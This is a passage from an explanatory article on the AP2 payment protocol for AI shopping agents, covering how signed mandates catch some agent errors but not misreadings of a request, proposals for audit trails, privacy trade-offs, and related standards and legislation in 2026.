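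Under AP2, the company that provides the agent may show the mandate to the user and then sign it with the company's own key instead of the user's. The company must keep this key out of the agent's reach. But if the user later disputes a purchase, the evidence that they approved it comes from the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

### One purchase through the chain

AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of trainers, the "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" in women's size 9. The open mandates allow one pair from one merchant for up to $200 and expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs both closed mandates within 20 seconds.

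Suppose the user had written, "Buy me the gold SuperShoes in my size for no more than $200, as long as I can return them." The table shows what would happen if the agent made one of four mistakes.

| Mistake | When it happens | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts a $249 pair in the cart | After the user signs | The credential provider refuses the payment |
| It picks the silver version | After the user signs | The merchant refuses the order, because that item isn't on the list |
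| It takes "my size" to be 8 | Before the user signs | The user notices, or signs the mistake and every later check passes |
| It leaves out the condition about returns | Before the user signs | The user notices, or signs a mandate without it |

AP2 reliably catches the first two because they are execution errors, and software can compare the cart with a precise rule. The other two are misreadings that become part of the rule. In the size 8 case, the merchant would correctly confirm that the cart matches the mandate.

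How easily the user could spot the wrong size depends on what the screen shows. In the sample open mandate, the size appears in the item's identification code but not in its title. If the trusted surface displayed only titles, the user would see "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" whichever size the agent had chosen. The merchant's final checkout includes the size in the title, but a user who had left the agent to finish the purchase wouldn't see it until afterwards.

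AP2 version 0.2 has no built-in limit for the condition about returns, although the first version had a field for refundability. Developers can add their own types of limit, and a merchant whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. The merchant can then ask the user to approve the final cart. This is a safe way to fail, but it only works if the agent includes the condition.

AP2 would also give the user a chance to stop the purchase of the $30 shirt. An agent that misread "find" as "buy" would have to ask for a signed mandate, and the trusted surface would show the user a purchase they had ruled out. This protection depends on the retailer. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of the shopping process, requires the merchant to refuse an order without a checkout mandate, but only when both sides support the AP2 extension. A shop that accepts an ordinary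 order from a logged-in account would still send the shirt.

An old mandate could also cause trouble because, like a much broader OAuth token, it can stay valid after the user changes their mind. Suppose the user recently authorised the agent to buy one of several shirts, and the agent never did. If that mandate is still valid, the agent could use it for the new task, although the user has now said not to buy. The specification doesn't cover how an agent chooses which mandate applies. It recommends the shortest practical expiry time, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

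### What the user approved and what the user asked for

According to the AP2 specification, the agent writes the mandates after it has determined what the user wants, and how it determines this is "outside of the scope of this specification". A valid signature therefore proves that the user approved the structured version of the request, but not that this version matches the user's words or that the user read it carefully.

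The specification also states that limits in the mandates let a merchant verify that a purchase matches "the User's intent". This is true only if the agent wrote the right limits. The specification's section on disputes is worded more carefully, describing the mandates as evidence of what the user and the companies saw.

Version 0.2 records less of the agent's interpretation than the first version. The agent still has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, but the mandates have no standard field for this paraphrase or for the user's own words. Precise limits that software can enforce replace a vague sentence that nobody could check automatically. This change is probably worthwhile for preventing wrong purchases, but it makes a misreading harder to investigate.

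A signature can also count against the user. The first version of the specification discusses an agent that picks blue shoes when the user asked for red ones. If the user approves the cart, the key evidence is a signed mandate for the blue shoes, which would help the merchant show that the user agreed to buy them. If the agent buys the blue shoes on its own, the evidence is the difference between the cart and the signed intent mandate, which would help the user. The specification presents these cases as guidance and leaves each payment network to decide who bears the loss.

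Massar, in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, quotes terms from the US chain Target under which purchases by a customer's AI agent are "considered transactions authorized by you". Under terms like these, a customer who told an agent not to buy a shirt might still have to pay for it, even with a perfect record of that instruction.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual proposal for resolving disputes between agents, notes that cryptography can prove that an agent took certain actions, but someone still has to judge whether those actions satisfied the user's mandate. Because this judgement takes the mandate as the standard, it can miss a mistake in the mandate itself. If the user wanted a different size but the agent wrote "size 8" in the mandate and delivered size 8, the agent would have satisfied the mandate.

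### Keeping the original words beside the rule

Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the original request with the rule the user approved. For the shirt, the rule might allow 15 minutes of searching but forbid any purchase or transfer of spending power to another agent. The user would check this rule before the agent started. If the agent had written "buy one shirt for up to $30" and the user had approved it without noticing the mistake, an investigator could find the misreading by comparing the rule with "do not buy it" in the original request.

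The proposal also links these entries to what happened at the shop. Each task gets a random reference number, which the provider includes in a signed record of the account, the agent and the approved rule. The retailer checks the rule before it accepts an order. Every company saves the reference number with its records in a form that reveals later changes. The user receives a short receipt in plain language, stating, for example, that the agent tried to check out and the retailer blocked the purchase.

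AP2 already provides part of this chain. The checkout hash links what the agent bought to how it paid, and the open mandates link both to the limits the user approved. Luitel's proposal would extend the chain back to the user's message.

The provider would hold the only copy of the message, which is a weakness because its own agent may be at fault. To address this, the signed mandate could include a hash of the message. An investigator could use the hash to check that the provider hadn't altered the message since the user signed, but the merchant couldn't use it to read the message. AP2 lets developers define new types of mandate, so they could add the hash without replacing the protocol.

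Keeping the user's original words helps people investigate a wrong purchase more than it helps prevent one. It also can't clarify a request that was ambiguous from the start. If the user had written only "get me a shirt for less than $30", those words would support either reading.

### The privacy cost of linking records

Anyone who holds a record joining the request, the purchase and the payment can learn more from it than from any of the separate records. A request may include a reason for buying something, such as an illness, that neither the shop nor the bank needs to know. Even a random reference number can connect a person's activity across services. Luitel therefore wants each reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

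AP2 and Verifiable Intent both use selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal one part of a signed record while hiding the rest. If a user would accept red or blue shoes and the agent buys the red ones, it can prove to the merchant that red was on the list without mentioning blue. The trusted surface can also add dummy entries, which make it harder to tell how many alternatives the user approved. The companies can join the separate records later if there is a dispute.

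A user may not notice a wrong charge until a monthly statement arrives, so companies have to keep the signed records long after the purchase. The longer they keep them, the more a data breach could expose. The AP2 specification doesn't set a retention period or define an automatic way to retrieve a checkout mandate, although it notes that such a method would be very useful.

### Standards bodies and the AI AGENT Act

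In spring 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines a user's consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The alliance wants to stop companies from developing incompatible ways to represent consent. Both are early drafts, with AP2 at version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent at 0.1. Two FIDO working groups are to continue the work on AP2.

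The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a broader version of the problem, and in February 2026 it published a draft concept paper about verifying that an agent has permission to act, tracing that permission back to a person and keeping records that others can check. Luitel reported in August that NIST was still reviewing comments. The initial project covers agents that work inside an organisation, where one body controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, although NIST may address public-facing and individual agents later. A shopping agent that deals with a retailer and a payment service is outside the project for now.

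Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) divides the bill into four parts. Large platforms would have to let users delegate access to an AI agent, and would have to make their services work with registered agents. Agents would owe users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that no contract could waive. The Federal Trade Commission would run the register of agent providers.

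The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user authorises to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. According to Luitel, these agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and NIST would have to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. But the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's request to the outcome across companies. In the shirt example, the agent's provider could keep a complete log of the search and the order, and the retailer still wouldn't know that the user had said not to buy.

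The published text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is the version Warner introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.
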